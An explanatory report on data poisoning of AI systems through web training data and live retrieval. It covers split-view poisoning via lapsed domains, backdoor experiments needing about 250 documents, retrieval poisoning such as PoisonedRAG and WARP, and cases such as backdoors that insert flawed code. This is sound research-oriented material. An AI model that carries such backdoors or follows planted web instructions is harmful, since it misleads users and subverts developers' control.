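# Attacks on the internet data that AI systems train on and retrieve

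## How internet data reaches an AI system, and who could alter it

Data poisoning means deliberately placing false or malicious material where an AI system will train on it or retrieve it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in material from the internet through two paths. The first is the training path, in which developers train a model on text and images that crawlers copy from the web in bulk. The second is the retrieval path, in which a model already in use can search the web and read individual pages to answer a question or carry out a task.

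An attacker can alter the data an AI system trains on or retrieves without entering the AI company's computers. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) contrasts this with conventional cyber operations, which usually need access to a protected system, and with propaganda, which needs an audience. Poisoning only requires routine data collection to pick up the altered material, and the person who gets a wrong answer may never see the page behind it. Precursors include search-engine manipulation, link farms and ideological editing campaigns on Wikipedia.

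### The training path

Suppose a volunteer keeps a web page with installation instructions and a screenshot for a small software library. The page can enter an AI system's training data after a crawler, a program that fetches pages and follows their links, requests a copy. Some AI developers run their own crawlers, and Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Others start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies part of the web and gives the archives away. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes an archive of 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts, collected between 2 and 18 June.

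When the collector downloads a page, it stores whatever the server at that address sends back, so it relies on whoever controls the server. Site owners can post a file named robots.txt to specify which parts of the site crawlers may visit, but this file gives the collector no evidence about the content.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two forms of dataset. One is a snapshot, a fixed copy of changing web content at a known time, such as the regular dumps of Wikipedia. The other is only a list of addresses, each with a caption or label, and anyone who wants the content must download it later. LAION-5B, a well-known image dataset, lists five billion image addresses with their captions. The images themselves would fill several hundred terabytes, and privacy and copyright law also discourage maintainers from publishing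 such collections outright.

The people a developer relies on depend on the form of the dataset. With a snapshot, the developer relies on the curator who made the copy and on the page having been sound at that moment. If a moderator repairs the page an hour later, the snapshot keeps the damage, which makes frontrunning poisoning (altering a page just before a scheduled copy) possible. With a list, the developer relies on the list's maintainer, on whoever wrote the download tool (often a third party), and on whoever controls each address on the day of the download. Control of an address may have changed since the maintainer drew up the list, and split-view poisoning exploits that change. In the volunteer's case, the caption would stay as listed, but the screenshot could be replaced with anything. Carlini and colleagues observe that practitioners treat these lists as if they fixed the content,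 although they fix only the addresses.

Users can detect altered files if a dataset supplies a cryptographic hash for each one. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file, and it changes if the file changes. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues found that very few datasets, and no modern ones, supplied hashes for their content. They warned the maintainers of the ten datasets in their study, and six then adopted integrity checks.

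Developers then filter the data. They typically strip out menus and advertisements, drop duplicates and spam, and discard pages that score badly on automatic measures of quality. Nobody can read billions of pages, so developers rely on these filters, which mostly test whether text looks useful or harmful. A false instruction in clean prose can score as well as a true one. Filtering still makes the outcome much less certain for an outside attacker. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden tampering with AI models, likens such attacks to "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether poisoned data survives the filters, whether the developer selects it for training, or whether it has the intended effect.

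Training has two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from the bulk collection by adjusting billions of numbers called weights. In post-training, the developer uses a smaller set of examples and ratings to shape how the model behaves. Most of that smaller set is private, so Banerjee and Aarne think an outsider can usually poison only the pre-training data, with exceptions such as public post-training datasets and users' thumbs-up ratings. After training, the model doesn't contain the volunteer's page as an item that someone could find and delete, and correcting the page on the web doesn't change the finished model.

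### The retrieval path

The same page reaches the retrieval path through a search index, a searchable store of pages that a crawler has already visited. Cloudflare lists the search crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity separately from the crawlers that gather training data. But OpenAI tells site owners that if they admit both its search crawler and its training crawler, it may use the results of one crawl for both purposes. An altered response to that crawl could then enter both the training data and the search index.

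When a user asks how to install the library, the system sends queries to a search engine, which ranks indexed pages by their apparent relevance and reputation. The developer relies on the search engine's operator for this ranking, and the operator relies on signals that outsiders can influence, such as a page's wording and the links that point to it. The main check is spam detection, which targets manipulation of the ranking more than errors in the pages.

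The system may then fetch the page again. Cloudflare lists the programs that do this, such as ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, under a third category, "AI Assistant". The server may send them a different page from the one it sent the search crawler a week earlier. Site owners also have less control over these fetches than over crawling. In December 2025, OpenAI removed wording that had committed ChatGPT-User to obeying robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

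Finally, the system adds the page's text to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The context also contains the user's request, so an instruction on the page can affect the output much as the user's own words do. Developers train models to disregard such instructions and add filters to catch them, but these measures do not verify that the installation steps are correct. If the answer cites its sources, the user can open them as a last check. An agent, a system that runs commands or sends messages by itself, may act before anyone checks.

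### Five ways to gain control of the content

An attacker's easiest option is to publish a new page instead of altering the volunteer's. Anyone can register a domain name or open a public code repository without permission. The difficulty is getting crawlers to collect the new page and search engines to rank it.

An attacker can also edit a page that many people contribute to, such as a Wikipedia article or a forum thread. The edit benefits from the page's reputation, but moderators may remove it. Carlini and colleagues cite research finding that Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average.

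Taking over the source gives the attacker longer control. The attacker might hack the volunteer's site, steal the password, pressure the volunteer, or buy the domain name once it lapses. Criminals have already bought the lapsed domains of defunct banks, and of script libraries that other websites still loaded, to steal data or spread malware.

An attacker can also intercept a page and alter it on its way to the collector, without changing the site itself. The volunteer could inspect the original every day and find nothing wrong. Whether an attacker can do this depends on four parts of the internet's infrastructure.

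The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a readable name into the numeric address of a server. The holder of a name leases it and must keep renewing the lease, or the name lapses and comes up for sale. An attacker who can change a name's DNS records, or forge the reply to a lookup, can send a crawler to a different server.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that route data between numeric addresses. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). BGP has no built-in way to verify these announcements, and the safeguards that engineers added later do not cover every network. A false announcement can therefore draw traffic through a network that should not be carrying it. A national telecom operator may not need a false announcement, because the traffic already crosses its cables.

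Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the "s" in "https", is the main defence against both kinds of diversion. The two ends of a connection agree on secret keys, so anyone in between sees only scrambled data, and any change to that data makes the connection fail. An attacker who diverts a TLS connection therefore gains little unless they can also impersonate the real site.

Certificates are meant to prevent that impersonation. A certificate is a statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name, signed by a certificate authority, one of a limited set of organisations whose signatures browsers accept. Before signing, the authority usually asks the applicant to show control of the domain, for instance by placing a file on the site or a record in its DNS. The authority relies on DNS and internet routing to check this proof, so an attacker who controls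 either during the check may obtain a genuine certificate for somebody else's site. Stealing the site's private key or coercing an authority would also defeat the protection.

A crawler benefits from all this only if it connects over TLS and its operator has set it to reject bad certificates. Even then, TLS protects the page only in transit and does not verify that its content is trustworthy. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can publish poisoned instructions there under a valid certificate.

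An attacker's remaining option is to break into an organization that handles the data, whether the crawler's operator, the host of a dataset, the search company or the AI developer. An intruder with enough access could insert data after the filters have run. A break-in can also help an attacker use one of the easier methods. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional case set in 2028, in which intelligence officers steal engineers' credentials, learn how an AI company filters its data, and then fill public code repositories with material that will pass the filters.

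### Attackers and their aims

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, devised a scale that gives "well-resourced" a definite meaning. It grades operations, as opposed to countries or groups, by five levels of operational capacity. The definitions, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce, set these rough upper limits:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operation |
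| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Amateur attempt |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional but opportunistic attack |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicate; also an insider with fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Standard operation by a leading state-sponsored group or intelligence agency |
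| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

On this scale, a well-resourced attacker is one at OC4 or OC5, the levels at which the definitions add state resources such as legal cover and the "interception of communication infrastructure". The most capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that such states value most. The budgets can mislead because, as RAND notes, a state reuses tools and access it has already paid for, so one more operation costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer.

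RAND built the scale to study the theft of model weights, and its 2024 list of attack methods leaves out the poisoning of training data. The levels therefore describe an attacker's capabilities without establishing how much capability poisoning requires, and published work makes different assumptions about that. Carlini and colleagues assume "a relatively unskilled, low-resource adversary", roughly OC1 or OC2. Hershkovitz also stresses the low barrier to entry, and counts criminals, corporate competitors and insiders among the plausible attackers. Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the most likely attackers, but say the diplomatic consequences of getting caught hold them back. Each level includes the capabilities of those below it, so a state can also use the methods available to less capable attackers.

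Attackers also have different aims. The simplest is to make a model less capable or less reliable. Adding random errors to the training data works poorly, because large models tolerate many of them. Carlini and colleagues stress that small amounts of carefully chosen error are far more effective. Another aim is to bias the model so that it favours, for example, one government's account of events whenever the subject comes up.

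A backdoor is a narrower behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The trigger can be an ordinary phrase, a random string or a recognisable setting. For example, a coding model might introduce subtle flaws only when its input shows signs of a government codebase. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a "secret loyalty", in which a model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations without any trigger, but they say it is unclear whether poisoned pre-training data alone could produce one.

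An attacker can corrupt a single answer or action without changing the model. If the volunteer's page contains a false installation step when an agent reads it, the agent may install the attacker's program.

People disagree about where the serious danger lies. Some think planting content on the open web is enough to cause serious harm, while others think live retrieval is the more exposed route. A third group thinks only states have the reach to carry out the most serious attacks, and a fourth expects practical obstacles to weaken most attempts. They also differ on whether more damaging attacks are easier to detect, how much timing and opportunity limit attackers, and whether integrity checks can block these routes.

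## The view that planting content on the open web is enough

Some researchers think an attacker can corrupt an AI system's training data cheaply and without breaking into anything. Hershkovitz, writing for the Institute for National Security Studies in Israel, argues that an attacker may only need to leave altered material where developers will probably collect it later, and that hobbyists, small activist cells and lone individuals could do this. Carlini and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by working out what an attack would cost.

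The view is right only if an outsider can get altered material into the training data and a small amount of it is enough to change a model that also trains on billions of sound examples. Carlini and colleagues focused on getting the material in. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much an attacker needs.

### How split-view poisoning works

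In hundreds of earlier papers on poisoning, researchers assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data and studied the resulting damage. Carlini and colleagues examined how an attacker could gain that ability. Someone who publishes a new page can only guess whether a developer will collect it. But when a dataset is a list of addresses, the maintainer publishes the list, so anyone can see which addresses the next downloader will visit.

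In the screenshot example, a maintainer's crawler finds the volunteer's image in 2021 and adds its address and caption to a list. In 2022, the volunteer stops paying for the domain name, and it goes back on sale. An attacker who has been checking the list for lapsed names buys the name and sets up a server that answers requests for the screenshot with a different picture. In 2023, a developer downloads the dataset. The download tool requests the listed address, receives the attacker's picture and stores it with the original caption.

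Carlini and colleagues call the attack split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the developer have seen two different things at the same address. The attacker doesn't need to know when the developer will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase gets the altered picture for as long as the attacker keeps the domain. The attacker is also the domain's registered holder, so there is no break-in to detect. People who downloaded the dataset before the purchase have the original picture and are safe.

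The attacker can't change the captions, which are stored in the maintainer's list, or add addresses to that list. They have to look for lapsed domains whose existing captions suit their purpose.

Carlini and colleagues did not study other ways of changing the content at an address, such as hacking the site, coercing its owner or altering unencrypted traffic. Those methods could only increase what an attacker can reach, so the measurements below are a lower bound that assumes the attacker does nothing more than make an ordinary purchase.

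### What an attacker could have bought in 2022 and 2023

To find out how much of a dataset was for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten datasets of images with captions or names. They did this from two data centres, in May and August 2022, and treated a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record. They then checked whether a registrar, a company that sells domain names, was offering it. They left out names that speculators had already bought, because those are slow and expensive to buy.

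Finally, they ranked the available domains by the number of images each offered per dollar. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large collections of captioned images. That is roughly 41,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M.

The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in six of the datasets. The percentages and download rates are minimums from the paper, and the image counts follow from the percentages.

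| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 | 5 |
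| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 | 7 |

In the paper's table, the share of each dataset that $1,000 could buy ranges from 0.01% to 0.61%, while the text gives a slightly higher range of 0.02% to 0.79%. RAND's scale allows a budget of at least $1,000 for an amateur attempt.

Carlini and colleagues emphasise that older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed. This is true of the percentage of images an attacker could buy, but not of the number: $1,000 would have bought about 190 images in PubFig and more than 200,000 in each of the three largest datasets. Which measure matters depends on whether an attacker needs a certain percentage of the data or a certain number of examples, a question Souly and colleagues later took up.

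A new dataset isn't safe either. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, the day it was released, and found that domains costing less than $1,000 in total already accounted for 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, so some of the earliest domains had lapsed before its release.

The risk depends on whether people still download the datasets from their original addresses. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, choosing the three that hosted the most images among those for sale and another three at random. For twelve months from August 2022, they ran a server that logged requests but always replied that the image was missing, so they poisoned nothing.

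The server received about 15 million requests a month, and 77% of the traffic carried a label built into img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading such datasets. To exclude web crawlers and other users, the researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six, and if those images made up at least half of its requests. They still counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. According to the paper, this total covers six months, although the server ran for twelve. The count probably misses some downloads, because anyone who split a download across several internet addresses would have failed the test.

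These figures describe 2022 and 2023, before six of the datasets adopted integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack, but the figures show that for years anybody with a credit card could have decided what some dataset users received.

### Whether a thousand images can change a model

Controlling 0.01% of a dataset helps an attacker only if the altered images affect the model. Earlier researchers had poisoned models that learn from captioned images, but they used datasets of about three million images and chose the captions themselves. Carlini and colleagues wanted to know whether the attack still worked on a dataset more than a hundred times larger, with captions the attacker can't change.

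The researchers used CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with text and can classify an image by picking the label that fits best. They chose ten labels, such as "apple", and for each one found 1,000 captions in LAION-400M that contained the word and belonged to images on lapsed domains. The domains for all ten labels cost no more than $1,000 in total. In their own copy of the dataset, the researchers replaced the 1,000 images for each label with a single unrelated picture. Training therefore repeatedly paired the picture for "apple", for example, with captions containing that word.

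After training, the model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label in six of the ten cases. Each attack used 1,000 images, which is 0.00025% of the dataset. The researchers also tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag ten harmless pictures as unsafe by pairing each one with captions that the dataset's makers had already marked as unsafe. This worked for nine of the ten.

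Ten targets are a small sample, and the researchers trained only one model, which carried all twenty attacks at once. The 60% could easily have been 40% or 80% with other pictures. The damage is also narrow, since each successful attack makes the model misread one particular picture and the model otherwise works normally. Still, the test removes two reasons for thinking that large datasets are naturally resistant to attack. Attacks succeeded without the attacker writing the captions, and with only a thousand bad images among hundreds of millions of sound ones.

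The $60 price doesn't apply directly to chatbots. They learn mainly from text, and much of that text comes from snapshots such as Common Crawl's, which an attacker can't alter by buying a lapsed domain afterwards. The attacker has to have the altered page in place when the crawler visits, either by keeping it online for a long time or by frontrunning poisoning. They also may not know how many of their pages the developer will use. The number of pages an attacker needs therefore matters a great deal for language models.

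### A fixed number of documents

Before 2025, researchers usually described the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of a language model's pre-training data. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison because developers train them on more text. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested that assumption.

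They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). They followed a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or a piece of one, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, so the smallest collection had 6 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each collection at random places and trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

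The researchers used a harmless backdoor, meant to make a model write normally until a trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained a passage from an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, without first turning the model into a chatbot. A backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests would have been more worrying, but a model fresh from pre-training has not yet learned to refuse anything, so they would have had no change to measure.

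To test a model, the researchers gave it the openings of 300 texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

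The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one, but the extra text made no visible difference. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training across the models, after each had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents. This was clearest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

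The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest collection, which had 260 billion tokens, or about one token in 620,000. The next table compares this fixed amount of poisoned text with the older assumption that an attacker needs 0.1% of the data. The last row comes from outside the experiment and uses an estimate, cited by Carlini and colleagues, that a model with 500 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens.

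| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 500 billion (extrapolated) | 11 trillion | 6.5 million | 0.000004% |

An attacker who must poison a fixed percentage of the training data needs more documents as models grow, from thousands to millions. Getting 6.5 million documents into a training set would take a large operation, and someone might well notice it. If a fixed number is enough, the work stays the same as models grow, and one person could publish 250 pages in an afternoon. The poison also becomes harder for defenders to find, because a random sample of a larger dataset is less likely to contain any of it. Souly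 and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger datasets draw on more places where an attacker could plant something.

### Why the amount of clean data matters so little

In earlier work on poisoning, Dillon Bowen and colleagues (2024) found that larger models learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues mention this as part of the explanation, because it could offset the dilution from extra clean text. It can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoor worked about equally well when they kept the model the same size and quadrupled the clean text.

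A simpler explanation is probably that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger. The model learns nothing from clean documents about what should follow the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't contradict what it learned from the poisoned ones. If this is right, the result applies to backdoors with rare triggers and may not apply to other aims. An attacker who wants a model to give a false account of a famous war has to compete with all the accurate accounts in the training data, and a larger dataset contains more of them. Souly and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

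They did test a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open family of language models whose makers published saved copies from many points in training, so they could resume training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on largely determined whether the attack worked.

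Models train in batches, groups of examples that the model processes before each adjustment of its weights. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. They suspect that learning it takes a certain number of separate adjustments, however many poisoned examples are in each batch. They also gave Pythia fully poisoned batches at three points in its training. Four batches, or about 4,100 examples, were enough for a strong effect each time, whether the model had seen a quarter of its clean data or nearly all of it. The number 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of spreading the poison. The more general finding is that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly depends on the amount of clean data.

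The same held for fine-tuning, a common form of post-training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. They got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes.

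They also fitted equations to these results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and the switch to German, the success rate S was roughly

S = (2/n)^(0.9^p)

where n is the total number of examples and p is the number of poisoned ones. With no poison, S is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9, so the exponent shrinks quickly towards zero and S rises towards 1. Solving for p shows that the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is extremely slow. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. For the Pythia models, the best equation did not include the amount of clean data at all. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations might fit the same points about as well, so these should not be stretched far beyond the range of the experiments.

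The fine-tuning results are less relevant to the open web than the pre-training results, because an outsider can seldom reach fine-tuning data. They also show that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on settings the attacker can't see, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model's weights change at each update. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 80% success took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate the researchers tried and 90 at the lowest. An attacker who plants the bare minimum may therefore fail, although planting several times as much would still take little effort.

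### What later training does to the backdoor

In the experiments so far, the clean data was mixed in with the poison or came before it. Clean data that comes afterwards has more effect. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia until its backdoor, a switch to German, worked almost every time, and then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor gradually weakened. The rate depended on how they had spread the poison, but they had compared only three mixtures and didn't claim to know the pattern.

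In the fine-tuning tests with Llama, order mattered even more. The backdoor worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data. When they all came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. An attacker who plants pages on the open web can't choose the order in which a model trains on them, but if the developer shuffles the data, the poison will be spread evenly anyway.

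Souly and colleagues also trained models that had the German backdoor on German questions with English answers, to imitate part of the post-training that a model goes through before release. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero on Pythia.

This is the paper's strongest evidence against its own warning, but it is not decisive, because the added training directly opposed the planted behaviour. Safety training might also remove a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, since it teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It is less clear that it would remove a backdoor that inserts faulty code, which a developer might never think to train against. Other studies disagree about whether backdoors survive post-training. Souly and colleagues call the question open and say they have not demonstrated a complete attack,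 from planted documents to a finished chatbot.

The researchers also acknowledge that they studied only a small set of simple behaviours, and don't know whether a complicated one, such as an agent that takes harmful actions only in certain settings, would need more documents. They class the gibberish backdoor as the simplest type, in which the trigger just makes the model's output turn into nonsense. They also assumed an attacker could place documents directly in the training data. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters, and pages that end in random characters would be among the easier ones to catch.

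Policy writers have sometimes claimed more than the experiment showed. Banerjee and Aarne say it suggests that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size". The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and a training set of 11 trillion tokens would be more than 40 times the size of the largest one Souly and colleagues used. The number of documents needed stayed flat while the data grew twentyfold, which is a good reason to expect it to stay fairly flat beyond that, but the experiment didn't test this.

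### Reported cases outside the laboratory

If planting content is cheap, someone has probably done it already. Hershkovitz writes that data poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four real-world cases, but in the same memorandum he describes attacks on the training stages of large language models as "largely theoretical" for models in use.

The cases fit the second statement better. Two are research. Carlini and colleagues poisoned no public dataset, and a 2018 demonstration showed that altered data could make a model recommend the wrong doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. A third was a real incident involving Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users fed it racist messages, it began to repeat them, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. But Tay learned from its conversations as they happened, so its attackers didn't have to get anything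 past a crawler or a filter.

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that in 2025 a researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" gave DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, a backdoor around its safety training by planting text in public code repositories. However, the source they cite is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

Hershkovitz's remaining case, and the largest, is the Pravda network, a group of more than 180 websites that pose as news outlets and spread Russian government narratives. Citing French government investigators and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Hershkovitz reports that over 1,900 links to these sites have appeared in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, about half of them in Russian. This is good evidence that a determined group can place material where crawlers will find it, without breaking into anything.

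It is weaker evidence that the material has changed any model. Hershkovitz says the network "successfully poisons AI training data", and supports this by noting that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot gave no warning when people asked about topics the network covers. A missing warning doesn't show what a model learned in training. Even if a chatbot had repeated one of the network's stories, it might have found the story through a web search rather than learned it in training.

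## The view that live retrieval is the more exposed path

Some researchers think an attacker does better to alter what a finished system finds on the web than what a developer will train on.

People who hold this view argue mainly that retrieval leaves the attacker less to guess. Someone who plants pages for training can't control whether the next training run includes them, and may wait many months to find out. With retrieval, the attacker can ask the chatbot the relevant question, read the answer and revise the page. The effect can begin once a search engine indexes the change, and the attacker can target a single question, such as how to reach a bank's support line. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) also point out in *PoisonedRAG* that poisoning a model in training can be difficult when a large company built it, whereas text planted for retrieval works without changing the model.

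But attacks on retrieval are less permanent than attacks on training. A planted page affects only the answers that draw on it, and the effect ends when a moderator deletes the page or the search engine drops it. A backdoor learned in training remains in the model wherever anyone runs it. Attacking retrieval therefore suits someone who wants to sell a fake product this month better than someone who wants hidden flaws in a government's software years from now.

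### Two conditions for success

Zou and colleagues studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up texts in a collection before it answers. A retriever converts the question and each text in the collection into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then picks the few texts whose lists are closest to the question's and adds them to the model's context.

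A planted text changes the answer only if the retriever picks it and the model then follows it, despite the other texts and whatever the model learned in training. The chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes once retrieved)

Suppose an attacker publishes a page with a false installation step for the volunteer's software library, and 1,000 people ask a chatbot how to install the library. The search returns the attacker's page for 300 of them, and 120 of those 300 answers include the false step. The chance of retrieval is 30% and the chance of influence after retrieval is 40%, so the attack succeeds in 12% of cases (0.3 × 0.4). A more persuasive page could raise that to 30% at most, because the other 700 searches don't return it. If every search returned the original page, the attack would succeed in 40% of cases.

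The formula assumes that the false step appears in an answer only if the system has retrieved the page. Researchers can make sure of this by planting invented names. If they plant a common misconception instead, the assumption might not hold, because a model could give the wrong answer without retrieving the page. Counting those answers would make the attack look more effective than it was.

The two conditions can conflict, because a text that merely repeats the user's question would match it almost perfectly but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts, one to resemble the question and the other to carry the false answer. When they added five such texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine texts, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time, although their headline figure is 90%. The attacker could not see the collection,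 the retriever or the model.

Five texts in a collection of that size is about one in 540,000. The amount of clean material hardly protects the system, as with the poisoned training documents that Souly and colleagues studied, but here the reason is that the retriever passes only the few closest matches to the model and leaves out nearly all the genuine texts. A follow-up, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), describes an attack that needs only one planted text per question and outperformed earlier methods on several collections.

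### From a closed collection to the open web

These figures are for attackers who could already add texts to the collection and knew the question in advance. On the open web, search engines also consider reputation, so a new page that matches the question perfectly may still appear far down the results. Companies spend more than $80 billion a year to get their pages ranked higher, which suggests that doing so is hard. An agent may also rewrite the user's question as a dozen searches that the attacker never sees.

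*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes a way around this. An attacker can add a comment to a page that already ranks well instead of pushing a new page up the rankings. The Cornell Tech researchers call the attack WARP, for Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning, and aimed it at deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a report with citations.

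Three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, were tested on 176 questions across 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription, choosing a dating app or finding a Mexican restaurant in Austin. Between 17% and 23% of the URLs they retrieved were on sites where anyone can post, most often Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved at least one user-written page more than once, for differently worded questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube page for 11 questions in a single topic. An attacker who comments on such a page therefore doesn't need to predict how a user will phrase the question.

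The researchers built a test framework that sat between the agent and the search engine, and they posted nothing on live sites. Whenever a search returned the target page, the framework added a recommendation for something that doesn't exist, such as a restaurant called Sol Azteca. Otherwise, the agent saw only genuine results. In the main test, the framework added about 13 words to the snippet, the extract of about 25 words that accompanies a search result. In a second test, it added about 130 words to the end of a complete Reddit thread.

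| Test | Agent | Altered page returned | Mention once returned | Mention in all reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One page, snippet | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| One page, snippet | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| One page, snippet | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Three pages, snippet | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Three pages, snippet | STORM | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
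| Three pages, snippet | OmniThink | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| Three pages, full thread | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| Three pages, full thread | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| Three pages, full thread | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

The final column is the product of the previous two columns, apart from rounding. For STORM with one altered page, 0.762 × 0.486 is about 0.37. The paper's most quoted result, a mention rate of 38–51%, applies only when the agent has retrieved the altered page. The abstract presents it as a share of all reports, but the actual share of all reports was 22–37%.

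These are high rates for a sentence that anyone could post, but the snippet test favours the attacker in several ways. A real search engine selects which part of a thread to show, and a new comment at the bottom may never appear in the snippet. The framework always included the planted words in the snippet, where they made up about a third of what the agent saw of that page. The researchers also picked their target pages from the agents' own search records, while a real attacker would have to infer which pages to target from ordinary searches. All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, and a current model might be less easily influenced.

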